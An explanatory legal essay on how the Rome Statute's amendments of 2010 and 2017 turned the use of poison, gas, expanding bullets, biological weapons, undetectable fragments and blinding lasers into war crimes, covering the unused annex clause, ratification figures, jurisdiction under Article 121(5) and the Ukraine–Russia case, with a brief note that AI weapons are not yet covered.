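# The Rome Statute's weapons amendments and the criminalization of prohibited AI weapons

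## How a banned weapon becomes a war crime at the International Criminal Court

The *Rome Statute* is the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court and defines the crimes it can try. The Court tries individuals, not states, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Article 8 lists the war crimes, a few of which consist solely of using a forbidden kind of weapon. In 2010 the states that had joined the treaty, called states parties, extended the crimes of using poison, poison gas and expanding bullets from wars between states to civil wars. In 2017 the Assembly of States Parties, which adopts amendments, added the use of biological weapons, weapons that wound with fragments invisible to X-rays, and blinding lasers.

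Weapons that rely on artificial intelligence are not on the list, and no treaty specifically bans them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. "AI weapon" is a looser term that also covers systems in which a person still decides to fire but software trained on data has done some of the earlier work, such as picking out possible targets in drone footage. It also includes weapons that use such software only to steer or navigate.

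### A ban on states and a crime for persons

Weapons law consists mostly of promises between states. A state that joins a ban treaty agrees not to make, keep or use the weapon, and if it violates the treaty, the other parties can complain, impose sanctions or demand compensation. But prosecuting a general for using the weapon requires a separate rule that makes individuals criminally liable for its use, and a court with the power to apply that rule.

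The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a class of weapons but defines no international crime and sets up no court. Its parties, 163 of them by July 2009 according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the Review Conference* (2009), may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins as weapons, and each must take the necessary measures to prohibit and prevent such activity at home. Whether an officer who ordered the release of anthrax would face a judge therefore depended mainly on the criminal law of the arresting state. The legal scholar William Schabas, in *Chemical Weapons* (2013), makes the same observation about the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which expressly forbids use but does not make it an international crime.

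A ban and a crime can also cover different conduct. Belgium, the state behind most of the weapons proposals at the Court, at first wanted to criminalize "any military preparations" to use chemical weapons. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2014), Belgium proposed dropping those words after other states commented, because every weapons crime in Article 8 concerns only use. Stockpiling a weapon may breach a ban treaty, but it is not in itself a weapons crime at the Court. A supplier can be liable only if someone else uses or attempts to use the weapon, under the general rule on providing the means for a crime in order to facilitate it.

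Belgium made a second correction in the same round. Its draft had described the forbidden weapons "as defined by and in violation of" the ban treaties. But a state might accept the new crime without having joined the ban, and then nobody on its territory could use the weapon "in violation of" a treaty that did not bind that state. Belgium proposed to keep only "as defined by", so that the crime would use the ban's definition but would not depend on which states had joined the ban.

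Judges cannot turn a weapons ban into a war crime by reading the Rome Statute broadly. Article 22 requires them to construe each crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. States must therefore write the crime into the Statute, but they disagree about whether the act must already be a crime under customary international law, the rules that bind states through general practice accepted as law. Custom can make an act criminal without any treaty. According to a passage reproduced on the blog EJIL: Talk!, a few delegations in the debate on the 2017 amendments held that a customary criminal prohibition was a prerequisite for a new war crime, or at least a key factor. The amendment procedure contains no such condition, but the argument has some basis because Article 8 introduces its lists as serious violations of "the laws and customs"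 of war.

### What the Court can try

The Court can normally act only if the alleged crime took place on the territory of a state party or the accused is a national of one. A state that has not joined the Court can also accept its jurisdiction over a particular crime by declaration. A referral by the United Nations Security Council can extend jurisdiction to the territory and nationals of non-parties without their consent, provided no permanent member vetoes it. Syria was a non-party throughout the gas attacks of its civil war, and Russia and China vetoed a referral in 2014, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* recounts. Even where it has jurisdiction, the Court cannot pursue a case while a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it.

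Article 8 lists war crimes separately for international armed conflicts, which are wars between states, and non-international armed conflicts, which are wars between a state and armed groups or among such groups. Riots and sporadic violence do not count as armed conflicts. Excluding breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the 1998 text had 26 entries for international conflicts and 12 for non-international ones, so the same act could be a crime at the Court in one kind of war but not in the other.

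A separate document, the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, lists the facts a prosecutor must prove for each crime. Its introduction (2000) requires that the accused acted with intent and knowledge, unless the text provides otherwise. For the crime of using poison in a non-international conflict, the elements printed in the Assembly of States Parties' *Amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2010) require the prosecutor to show that the accused employed a toxic substance or a weapon that releases one, that the substance ordinarily causes death or serious damage to health, that this happened in connection with an armed conflict, and that the accused knew the facts that made it an armed conflict. The crime of using expanding bullets also requires that the accused was aware the bullets would uselessly aggravate suffering.

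The elements of the weapons crimes do not require civilian deaths. A commander who gasses a village can already stand trial for attacking civilians, whatever the weapon. The weapons crimes matter when the target is lawful, such as a column of soldiers on an empty road, and only the choice of weapon makes the attack a crime.

### The list of 1998 and the bargain behind it

The Rome Statute began with three usable weapons crimes, all confined to international armed conflicts: employing poison or poisoned weapons; asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases "and all analogous liquids, materials or devices"; and bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. The underlying prohibitions date from between 1899 and 1925. In *Prohibited Weapons and the Belgian Amendment* (2010), Schabas wrote that such weapons "rarely if ever figure in modern warfare", but three years later sarin was used in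 the attack on Ghouta, Syria.

Delegates had set out to do more, but in *Les premiers amendements au Statut de Rome* (2011), Gérard Dive, a Belgian justice official, writes that the talks stalled on two points, weapons of mass destruction and non-international conflicts. The draft sent to Rome in April 1998 contained parallel weapons crimes for international and non-international conflicts. Negotiators quietly dropped the crimes for non-international conflicts, over objections from Sweden and Australia.

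Negotiators argued longer over weapons of mass destruction. A week before the conference ended, the draft still made it a crime to use biological agents or toxins, or chemical weapons as the 1993 convention defines them. It also contained a general prohibition of indiscriminate or needlessly cruel weapons, broad enough to cover nuclear ones. Negotiators narrowed that prohibition to exclude nuclear weapons. Some non-nuclear states then objected, in Schabas's account, that it was hypocritical to exempt only nuclear weapons while punishing the use of the "poor man's" weapon of mass destruction, and the biological and chemical crimes were also dropped. Jordan's delegate said he would find it hard to explain why the treaty prohibited flattening bullets but not nuclear weapons or laser guns.

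Lawyers still disagree about what the deal removed. In *Can the ICC Prosecute for Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria?* (2013), Dapo Akande argued that the remaining wording on poison and gases still covers many chemical weapons. He argued that an interpreter must start from the text and may use drafting history only to resolve ambiguity. The wording on gases comes from the 1925 Geneva Protocol, whose drafters meant it to cover chemical weapons. Kevin Jon Heller replied in Opinio Juris' *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2015) that all 120 states that voted for the treaty knew the proposal to criminalize these weapons had failed. The law of treaties gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. Heller warned that judges who override a negotiated bargain will scare off the nuclear-armed states the Court most needs as members.

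Akande has the better case on chemical weapons. The Elements of Crimes describe the gas crime as the use of a substance that kills or seriously harms "through its asphyxiating or toxic properties", which fits sarin and chlorine. A commenter under Heller's post asked what the crime would cover if it did not cover them. Biological weapons are a harder case because a germ that infects is neither a gas nor obviously a poison, and Article 22 resolves that kind of doubt in favour of the accused.

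### The annex clause

A narrower version of the general prohibition survived as Article 8(2)(b)(xx), the annex clause. It criminalizes the use of a weapon or method of warfare that meets three conditions, but only in international armed conflicts.

The weapon must be "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" or "inherently indiscriminate", in violation of the law of armed conflict. The suffering test protects soldiers from wounds that serve no military purpose. The indiscriminateness test protects civilians from weapons that nobody can aim at a military target, or whose effects nobody can contain. Dahl (2017), in *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(xx)*, traces the clause to the 1907 Hague Regulations and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Both tests concern the nature of the weapon, so a careless strike with an ordinary missile meets neither. There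 is little other guidance. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a similar crime in its statute, with no annex, but its prosecutors never used it.

The weapon must also be "the subject of a comprehensive prohibition", a phrase the Rome Statute does not define. Mexico, which wanted nuclear weapons on the list, conceded in its 2009 paper to the Assembly that the annex route would require a ban by treaty. It is less clear how complete the ban has to be. "Comprehensive" could mean that the treaty forbids every use without exception, or that nearly every state has accepted it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons meets the first definition but not the second, since no nuclear-armed state has joined.

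Last, the weapon must appear in an annex to the Rome Statute, and states can add it only by amending the treaty under the "relevant provisions" of Articles 121 and 123. No annex exists, so nobody can commit this crime yet, and Schabas calls the clause an "empty shell".

### From proposal to entry into force

The "relevant provisions" also govern the addition of a new entry to Article 8 itself. Any state party has been able to propose an amendment since July 2009, seven years after the Rome Statute took effect. It sends the text to the UN Secretary-General, who circulates it to the other states parties. At its next meeting, held at least three months later, the Assembly decides by a majority of those present and voting whether to take up the proposal. It may then deal with the text directly or convene a Review Conference.

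Adoption requires consensus or, if that fails, the votes of two thirds of all states parties, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Practice is stricter than this rule, because the Assembly's working group on amendments agreed in its 2014 report to forward only proposals with broad support, preferably consensus. Several delegations at the time wanted no new crimes until the Court had consolidated its existing jurisdiction. States with doubts can still let a proposal pass by consensus. In 2017 some chose not to oppose the new weapons crimes, and one delegation disassociated itself from them without blocking them, according to the Assembly of States Parties (2017).

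To be bound by an adopted amendment, a state must ratify or accept it through its own procedures and deposit the document with the Secretary-General. Under Article 121(5), which covers amendments to the articles that define the crimes, the amendment enters into force for that state one year after the deposit, with no minimum number of ratifications required. The United Nations' *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017) records that the 2017 amendment on undetectable fragments first took effect on 2 April 2020, for Luxembourg alone. If a state party has not accepted an amendment, the Court may not try the new crime when that state's nationals commit it or when it happens on that state's territory.

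Amendments to most other articles follow Article 121(4). An amendment takes effect one year after seven eighths of the states parties, 105 out of 120, have ratified it. It then binds all of them, including the 15 that did not ratify. A state that objects can leave the treaty at once. The Assembly chose this route in 2015 to delete Article 124, which lets a new member keep its nationals and territory out of the Court's war crimes jurisdiction for seven years.

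### Why the annex is still empty

It is uncertain which of the two rules would apply to an annex. Paragraph 5 covers amendments "to articles 5, 6, 7 and 8", and an annex to the Rome Statute is, read literally, not part of Article 8, so the seven-eighths rule would govern. Using a listed weapon would then not become a crime for years, if ever, but once it did, it would be a crime even for states that had refused the listing. The alternative is to treat a new entry in the annex as an amendment to Article 8, because each entry completes the definition of a crime in that article. This seems the sounder view, since states that reserved the right to consent to new crimes are unlikely to have left a way around it. But the annex clause does not specify which paragraph applies, and no court has had to decide the question.

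Belgium circulated informal proposals in February 2009 that included a draft annex. By October, without waiting for an answer, it had turned the annex into a direct amendment of Article 8 covering biological weapons, chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, "in order to make sure", in the words of the proposal, that paragraph 5 applied. Mexico's nuclear proposal would also have amended Article 8 directly, to avoid the need for a treaty ban.

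The annex is still empty largely because states have chosen to amend the Statute directly. A direct amendment needs the same votes as an addition to the annex and no more ratifications, and its sponsors do not have to show that the weapon is inherently cruel or indiscriminate, or that a comprehensive ban exists. It can also cover civil wars, which the annex clause cannot. The other reason is the dispute over nuclear weapons, because any attempt to use the annex clause raises the question of whether they would be added next. In May 2017 Dahl, a former Judge Advocate General of Norway, pointed out that blinding lasers were still outside the Court's jurisdiction, although states had banned them by protocol in 1995.

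## The weapons amendments of 2010 and 2017

Belgium proposed weapons amendments in 2009. The Assembly sent only the most modest of them to the Review Conference in Kampala, Uganda (31 May to 11 June 2010). It referred the rest to a new working group on amendments, which took eight years to agree on any of them.

### Kampala: three old crimes extended to civil wars

The Kampala amendment added the crimes of using poison, poison gas and expanding bullets to the list of war crimes for non-international armed conflicts, using the same wording as the list for international ones. Belgium also copied the elements of these crimes, changing only the type of conflict. According to the conference's official records (International Criminal Court, 2010), supporters stressed that the amendment created no new crimes and only extended the Court's jurisdiction over existing ones. Eighteen states from every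 region co-sponsored it, including Germany, Mexico, Cambodia and Burundi.

The provisions on poison and gas caused little dispute. The conference accepted, and stated in the resolution's preamble, that using these weapons in civil wars was already a serious violation under customary international law. A footnote to the elements of the gas crime provides that nothing in them prejudices other rules on chemical weapons. This allowed states to extend the crime to civil wars without settling which chemical weapons it covers.

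Expanding bullets were harder to criminalize because police forces use them. Such a bullet tends to stay in the body it hits, so it is less likely to pass through a hostage-taker and kill the hostage behind him. The conference's working group noted that there was "no absolute prohibition" on these bullets, so the preamble limits the crime to using them "to uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect".

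That condition is stricter than the elements, which require only that the accused was aware the bullets would have this effect. A soldier who knows what expanding bullets do, and loads them because the depot has no others, meets the elements but arguably not the preamble. After the adoption, France insisted that the resolution "makes up a whole" and that the crime requires the purpose described in the preamble. Canada and two non-parties, Israel and the United States, associated themselves with the statement. Preambles to resolutions are not part of the Rome Statute, so judges may treat this one as evidence of what the drafters meant but need not apply it as law. The defence would still have a good argument that the purpose is required, because Article 22 gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity.

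The exemption for police work has a weaker basis. The elements of every war crime require a link to an armed conflict, and the conference reasoned in the preamble that law enforcement therefore falls outside the Court's jurisdiction. This doesn't settle whether the exemption applies when police storm a building during a civil war. Two states have tried to settle the question in declarations deposited with the United Nations. The Czech Republic (2015) interprets the bullet crime as excluding police operations that are not direct participation in the conflict, such as freeing hostages or stopping hijackers. New Zealand (2020) exempts law enforcement by police or soldiers who choose these bullets to avoid harming civilians.

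The conference adopted the amendment by consensus on 10 June 2010. It was the first change to the Rome Statute. Geiß (2011), in *Poison, Gas and Expanding Bullets*, reported that some lawyers welcomed the amendment as a milestone, while others saw it as proof that the Statute could not deal with prohibited weapons in an up-to-date way. The critics had a point, since the newest of the three prohibitions was 85 years old.

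### Three new crimes in 2017

The 2017 amendments created crimes for weapons that Article 8 had not specifically covered in any kind of war, and added each crime to the lists for both international and non-international armed conflicts. The Assembly of States Parties' *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017) contains the text and elements of each crime.

One crime is the use of weapons that employ microbial or other biological agents, or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production". It therefore covers germs made in a laboratory as well as those found in nature. Apart from the usual link to an armed conflict, and the accused's knowledge of it, the prosecutor need only prove that the accused used such a weapon. Unlike the poison crime, this crime has no condition about harm, so a toxin that made troops sick for a day could fall under it but not under the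 poison crime.

The crime on fragments has the same structure. It covers weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body, which makes them hard for surgeons to find. The word "primary" excludes many ordinary munitions. Using a grenade that has a plastic casing but wounds mainly with steel is not a crime under this provision, even when plastic splinters also lodge in the victim.

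The laser crime covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Blinding can be the weapon's sole combat function or one of several. A footnote defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling. The crime therefore excludes a device that dazzles for a few minutes. It also excludes a rangefinder that a soldier deliberately shines into an enemy's eyes, because its makers did not design it to blind.

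Unlike the other two crimes, the laser crime requires the prosecutor to show that the blinding was not an incidental or collateral effect of the legitimate military use of a laser system, including use against optical equipment. Armies aim lasers at sights and sensors, and someone may be looking through them. The phrase "the blinding" suggests that the weapon must have blinded someone, although the definition in Article 8 mentions only employing it. No court has had to decide whether blinding is required.

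### The negotiation

Belgium's proposal, which 13 delegations co-sponsored, at first covered a fourth weapon, anti-personnel mines. It no longer included chemical weapons, which had been in Belgium's 2009 text. According to the working group's November 2017 report to the Assembly of States Parties, Belgium argued that states or armed groups had recently used each of the four weapons or were increasingly likely to do so. The group discussed the proposal between February and October 2017 and found widespread support for it, but not consensus.

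The main objection, raised by a few delegations, was that using these weapons might not already be a crime under customary international law. A few treated customary status as a condition, or nearly one, for adding a crime to the Statute. Supporters replied that the amendments could be said to codify custom, but that neither the Statute nor earlier amendments required this. They added that the 1998 list already included acts that had not been customary crimes at the time, such as recruiting children and attacking peacekeepers.

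Opponents also questioned whether the four weapons deserved equal treatment, since support for the treaties banning them varied so much. They pointed out that the drafters in Rome had considered and rejected three of the four, and they saw no convincing reason to reopen that bargain. The report contains no direct reply to either point.

Some delegations warned of fragmentation, since an amendment that binds only some parties makes Article 8 differ from state to state. They also feared that new crimes would deter countries outside the underlying ban treaties from joining the Court. Supporters answered that new members could join under the original text alone and that existing members could decline the amendments. This is a fair answer to the concern about new members, but the freedom to decline amendments is what causes fragmentation. Others thought the timing was wrong, because states were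 threatening to withdraw from the Court and the Assembly was about to decide whether to activate the Court's jurisdiction over aggression.

In April, Belgium introduced a draft resolution modelled on the one from Kampala. In June it deleted the reference to customary international law because there was no general agreement that all the proposed crimes were customary. States had called the three Kampala crimes serious violations of "the laws and customs" of war in 2010, but in the final text of 2017 they called the new crimes serious violations of "the laws applicable" in armed conflict.

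The June meeting ended without a deal, and the working group's chair, May-Elin Stener of Norway, declined to propose her own text without consensus. To meet the three-month notice period, Belgium submitted its proposal directly to the UN Secretary-General, who circulated it on 15 August. Stener suggested a small group to work out the remaining differences, but in September most delegations doubted its value. In October the working group still could not recommend adoption.

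The working group reached agreement during the Assembly of States Parties' session in New York, where it met on 8, 11 and 13 December. According to its addendum for the Assembly, the group recommended three of the crimes and kept mines on its agenda. One delegation, which the addendum does not name, disassociated itself from the adoption. The Assembly adopted the three crimes by consensus on 14 December.

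Belgium's draft treated the whole package as a single amendment, which a state would have had to accept or decline as a unit. The adopted resolution instead contains three amendments, and states may ratify or accept "all or some" of them. This change probably also made the result easier to accept.

### Why customary status matters

Akande (2018), in *Customary International Law and the Addition of New War Crimes*, agreed with the supporters that custom is not a legal requirement, but found their examples weak. The crime of attacking peacekeepers applies only while they are entitled to the protection of civilians, so it is a special case of attacking civilians, which was already a crime under custom. A majority of delegations in Rome had considered the recruitment of child soldiers a customary crime, and a majority of the judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone held in 2004 that it had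 been one since at least 1996. In his view, the drafters in Rome generally left customary crimes out rather than going beyond custom.

Akande thought states were nonetheless right to care about customary law, mainly because of people whose governments never agreed to the new crime. When the Security Council refers a conflict to the Court, or a non-party accepts the Court's jurisdiction by declaration, the acts have usually already happened. If they were already criminal under custom, the accused has no complaint, but if they were crimes only under an amendment that did not bind his state, he can argue that the Court is applying a law that did not cover him when he acted.

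Immunity raises a similar difficulty. The courts of one state normally may not try another state's officials for what they did in office. Akande argues that this immunity does not extend to crimes under international law. But if an act is a crime only by treaty, an official whose state has not accepted that treaty remains immune. In Akande's view, states that could not try the official cannot delegate the power to do so to the Court, and they may not arrest him on its behalf.

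The amendment rules remove much of the problem. Article 121(5) already exempts states parties that have not accepted an amendment, and the preambles of both resolutions extend this exemption to non-parties, although lawyers dispute whether a preamble can do that. Akande pointed out that these exemptions cause the fragmentation the objectors had complained of, but thought this might be worth accepting, since writing a crime into the Statute can be a step towards making it a crime under customary law.

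His concern matters least for biological weapons, because he thinks few would doubt that using them is a customary crime. He takes no position on weapons that injure with non-detectable fragments or on blinding laser weapons. If a defendant ever raises these arguments, the case will most likely involve one of those two weapons.

### Who has accepted the amendments

The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, keeps the official record of acceptances. According to the United Nations' registration, the Kampala amendment first took effect on 26 September 2012, for San Marino. The November 2024 figures below come from the working group's 2024 report to the Assembly of States Parties.

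| Amendment | First in force | Accepting states, November 2024 | Accepting states, early December 2026 | Of these, in force for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison, gas and expanding bullets in civil wars (2010) | 26 September 2012 | 46 | 50 | 49 |
| Biological weapons (2017) | 2 April 2020 | 22 | 30 | 27 |
| Undetectable fragments (2017) | 2 April 2020 | 20 | 28 | 25 |
| Blinding lasers (2017) | 2 April 2020 | 20 | 28 | 25 |

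The Court has about 125 states parties, so two fifths of them have accepted the Kampala amendment and fewer than a quarter have accepted each of the others. The total may change by a few. The Assembly of States Parties (2025) regretted Hungary's notice of withdrawal, dated 2 June 2025. The *Rome Statute Campaign Update* (2025) from PGA, a network of parliamentarians that supports the Court, reports that Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they intended to leave.

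Acceptance of the 2017 amendments has been slower. By October 2017, seven years after Kampala, 34 states had ratified the 2010 amendment, whereas the biological weapons amendment had 22 ratifications nearly seven years after its adoption. Eight more states have since accepted it: Denmark, Seychelles, Andorra, San Marino and Spain in 2025, and Poland, Ireland and Finland in 2026. All eight also accepted the amendments on fragments and lasers, so the fragments amendment went from 25 acceptances on the United Nations status list of March 2026 to 28 in December. Finland deposited its acceptance on 1 December 2026, so the new crimes will apply to it from 1 December 2027.

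Few states have accepted some of the amendments without the others. Liechtenstein and Sweden accepted only the biological weapons amendment, in January 2022, which is why it has 30 acceptances and the other two have 28 each.

France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and South Korea have accepted none of the four amendments. Only three of the 33 African states parties, Botswana, Mauritius and Seychelles, have accepted the 2010 amendment, and only Seychelles has accepted those of 2017. Of the 30 states that have accepted the biological weapons crime, 25 are European, counting Cyprus. Austria, Italy and Portugal accepted the 2010 amendment but none of the later ones.

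Much of the delay looks like ordinary administrative slowness. Belgium took six and a half years to ratify the 2017 amendments, which it had proposed. Ireland co-sponsored the Kampala amendment in 2010 and ratified it in September 2026, on the same day as the three later amendments. Denmark, Seychelles and Ukraine also accepted all four amendments on a single day. This suggests that officials wait until they can take several amendments through parliament together, rather than deliberating at length over each weapon. Delegations compared their national ratification procedures at a meeting in July 2025, according to the Assembly of States Parties (2025).

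States also have little reason to accept the amendments quickly. Each acceptance takes effect on its own, so one state's delay does not hold up the others. A government that does not intend to use biological weapons gains little from a new crime that applies to its own soldiers.

Slowness does not explain every failure to ratify. France ratified the deletion of Article 124 in March 2018, so it can process an amendment when it wants to, and its statement at Kampala shows that it had reservations about how judges might interpret the bullet crime. For African governments, the wider quarrel with the Court is a plausible reason, and the three announced withdrawals are consistent with it. But most of those governments have accepted no amendment of any kind, so their absence reveals little about their views on weapons.

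### Mines and nuclear weapons

Belgium's mines proposal failed although it was technically as complete as the others. The draft crime was "using anti-personnel mines", and the elements submitted to the Assembly of States Parties defined these as mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. Anti-vehicle mines would have remained lawful, even if fitted with a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. The wording followed the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

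The likely obstacle to a mines crime was that some armies still wanted to use mines. South Korea, a state party to the Rome Statute, has never joined the mine ban, and the complaint about uneven support for the underlying treaties applies more to mines than to biological weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban. All five have accepted the three crimes of 2017, and Poland and Finland did so after their withdrawals had taken effect. Supporters of a mines crime would now have to persuade governments that support weapons crimes in general but want mines back.

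Mexico's proposal would make it a war crime to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons in an international armed conflict. In February 2017 Mexico told the working group that it would present an updated paper once the UN conference negotiating a nuclear ban had finished. The conference produced a treaty that July, but the political obstacle at the Court remained because two states parties, France and the United Kingdom, have nuclear weapons and rely on the threat of using them as a deterrent.

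Neither proposal has advanced much since. According to the working group's report to the Assembly of States Parties, the group met only twice in 2024, and Belgium and Mexico each presented their proposals "briefly" at one of those meetings, in September. The group also had newer proposals from Vanuatu on ecocide and from Sierra Leone on slavery and the slave trade. In 2025 it turned to the crime of aggression and reported on it to a special session of the Assembly in July.

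The sponsors could in principle force a vote, which they would need two thirds of the states parties, or 84 out of 125, to win. Belgium told the conference that it could not envisage adopting the Kampala amendment except by consensus. A vote on mines or nuclear weapons would also have little effect on the states that matter most, because those that voted no could decline to accept the amendment.

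## Whom the amended crimes reach

The Court can try a crime in the original Rome Statute if the accused is a national of a state party or the crime took place on a state party's territory. The second sentence of Article 121(5) sets a stricter rule for crimes added by amendment. If a state party has not accepted an amendment, the Court "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" when that state's nationals commit the new crime, or when anyone commits it on that state's territory. For example, the Court could not try a French soldier for using a blinding laser in Belgium, because France has not accepted the amendment covering those weapons, even though Belgium has.

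This is the usual reading, but Reisinger Coracini (2008), in *'Amended Most Serious Crimes'*, argued for an interpretation in line with the Court's ordinary jurisdiction, under which a link to one accepting state would presumably suffice. In a later talk, *Analysis and Open Discussion on Options Concerning Entry into Force* (2025), she explained that states still disagree about whether the sentence applies to the crime of aggression, because the aggression amendments contain their own rules on jurisdiction. The weapons amendments contain no such rules, and the resolutions that adopted them repeat the sentence almost word for word, so the usual reading is hard to avoid.

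### A blinding laser in a war between states

The table shows whether the Court could try a soldier for using a blinding laser in an international armed conflict. It covers cases where the amendment is in force for every state that has accepted it, the Security Council has not referred the situation, and no state has made a special declaration about jurisdiction.

| The soldier's state | In an accepting state | In a non-accepting party | In a non-party |
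|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting state | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Non-accepting party | No | No | No |
| Non-party | Disputed | No | No |

An amended crime is certain to apply only if both states in a conflict have accepted it. Most accepting states are European and many are allies, so a war between two of them is unlikely. An attack on one of them by a non-party is easier to imagine, but whether the crime would apply in that case is disputed.

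If the soldier uses poison gas instead, eight of the nine answers become "yes". Using poison gas in an international conflict has been a crime under the Rome Statute since 1998, so Article 121(5) does not apply and it does not matter which states have accepted an amendment. The Court would lack jurisdiction only over a non-party's soldier on a non-party's territory.

In a civil war, the gas crime depends on the 2010 amendment. The soldier's state is usually also the state where the fighting takes place, so its own acceptance of the amendment decides whether the crime applies. Kevin Jon Heller thinks the rule does the most harm here. In *The Rome Statute's Flawed Amendment Regime* (Opinio Juris, 2019), written when the Assembly extended the crime of starving civilians to civil wars, he pointed out that a government that might want to use a forbidden method at home can decline the amendment.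 He would have preferred the seven-eighths rule, which also binds states that object.

### Can a preamble exclude non-parties?

Article 121(5) mentions only states parties, but in the preambles to the 2010 and 2017 resolutions, the states parties confirmed their "understanding" that the same principle applies to non-parties. If that understanding has legal effect, both disputed answers in the table are "no".

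Heller argues in Opinio Juris' *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties* that the preamble sentence excluding non-parties has no legal effect. Article 21 tells the judges to apply the Rome Statute, the Elements of Crimes and the rules of procedure first, and none of these exempts non-parties from the weapons crimes. His main evidence is the crime of aggression, where states wrote the exclusion of non-parties into the Statute itself, as Article 15bis(5). The Kampala conference adopted the aggression amendments one day after the weapons amendment, so its delegates knew they could use either a preamble or an article. If a sentence in a preamble had been enough, they would not have needed the article.

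He also sees no good reason for the exclusion. A non-party's soldiers already risk prosecution for using poison gas on a state party's territory, and the states that joined the Court accepted that rule, so it is odd to exempt those soldiers when they use biological weapons.

The opposing argument starts from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which treats a treaty's preamble as part of the context for interpreting it, as Heller concedes. These preambles belong to resolutions, not to the Rome Statute, but the Convention also requires interpreters to take into account later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning. The states parties adopted the same understanding by consensus in 2010 and 2017, although one delegation disassociated itself the second time. It would be strange for judges to hold that the states parties had misunderstood their own amendment.

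The comparison with aggression is also weaker than it seems. According to Reisinger Coracini, delegates at Kampala set the conditions for trying aggression independently of the second sentence of Article 121(5). They therefore had to state every exclusion they wanted. For the weapons crimes, they kept that sentence and only had to explain how far it extended.

Finally, the exclusion avoids an anomaly. Without it, the Court could try a non-party's soldier for using a laser in an accepting state, but not a soldier from a state party that had declined the amendment. When a reader raised this, Heller replied that the difference would be reasonable because states parties have already accepted the Court's jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity and most war crimes. But he agreed with Akande that excluding non-parties would solve some difficult immunity problems in practice.

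A judge would have to decide whether the preamble interprets Article 121(5) or tries to change it. The judge must take an interpretation into account, but a change would be invalid because states can amend the Rome Statute only through the Statute's own procedure, which includes ratification. Heller's argument is stronger. The words "a State Party which has not accepted the amendment" do not naturally describe a state that never joined, and Article 12 already provides a rule for non-parties' nationals. But an accused person could point to two resolutions adopted by consensus, and a judge might hesitate to convict him against the stated intention of the states that wrote the crime.

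### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine ratified the Rome Statute and accepted all four weapons amendments on 25 October 2024. According to the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2024), the Statute took effect for Ukraine on 1 January 2025. The amendments did so on 25 October 2025. Russia is not a party to the Statute.

The Court can therefore try a Russian soldier who uses poison gas or expanding bullets against Ukrainian troops in Ukraine. It could do so even before Ukraine joined, because Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction over war crimes in an open-ended declaration starting from February 2014. Whether it can try a Russian soldier who uses a blinding laser or a biological weapon in Ukraine is disputed, because Ukraine has accepted the amendments but Russia is not a party to the Statute. If Heller is right, the Court can try him for acts since 25 October 2025. If the preamble is effective, it cannot.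 By contrast, Article 15bis(5) expressly bars the Court from trying Russians for aggression against Ukraine, as crimeofaggression.info notes.

Ukraine also declared under Article 124 that for seven years it would not accept the Court's jurisdiction over crimes in Article 8 "(as amended)" when its own nationals had probably committed them. Only 29 states have ratified the deletion of Article 124, so new members can still use it. Ukraine's exemption lasts until the start of 2032 unless Ukraine withdraws it sooner. The exemption covers every war crime in Article 8, including the new weapons crimes, but does not cover genocide, crimes against humanity, or any crimes by Russians. Officials described it as a compromise with the military, according to Syniuk (2025), in *Declaration under Article 124 of the Rome Statute*, although the Court had charged no Ukrainian before ratification.

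The declaration's effect is uncertain. Article 124 refers to crimes committed by a state's nationals "or on its territory", and the Coalition for the ICC, a network of organisations that supports the Court, described Ukraine's attempt to exempt only its nationals as the first of its kind. Syniuk sets out two readings proposed by the German lawyer Andreas Zimmermann. Under the first, the declaration bars the Court from trying Ukrainians for war crimes anywhere. Under the second, it only stops the Court from relying on their nationality, so the Court could still use its territorial jurisdiction to try them for war crimes committed in Ukraine. The declaration would then protect Ukrainian soldiers mainly when they fight inside Russia. Ukrainian legal advisers quoted by Lawfare prefer the broader protection and say that the declaration "removes existing risks" for the military.

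If the preambles exclude Russians and the declaration exempts Ukrainians everywhere, Ukraine's acceptance of the laser crime will cover neither country's nationals before 2032. It would cover a volunteer from another accepting state, such as Lithuania, who used a blinding laser in Ukraine.

### A referral by the Security Council

Lawyers disagree about whether a Security Council referral removes the limits in Article 121(5). In *Can the ICC Prosecute for Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria?*, Akande concluded that it does. He reasoned that Article 121(5) protects states that have not consented, and that consent is irrelevant to a referral. States had also assumed that a referral could bring aggression by non-parties before the Court. He acknowledged, however, that the second sentence of Article 121(5) is an order to the Court and contains no exception for referrals. By 2018 he was more cautious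 and warned against simply assuming that the sentence does not apply to referrals.

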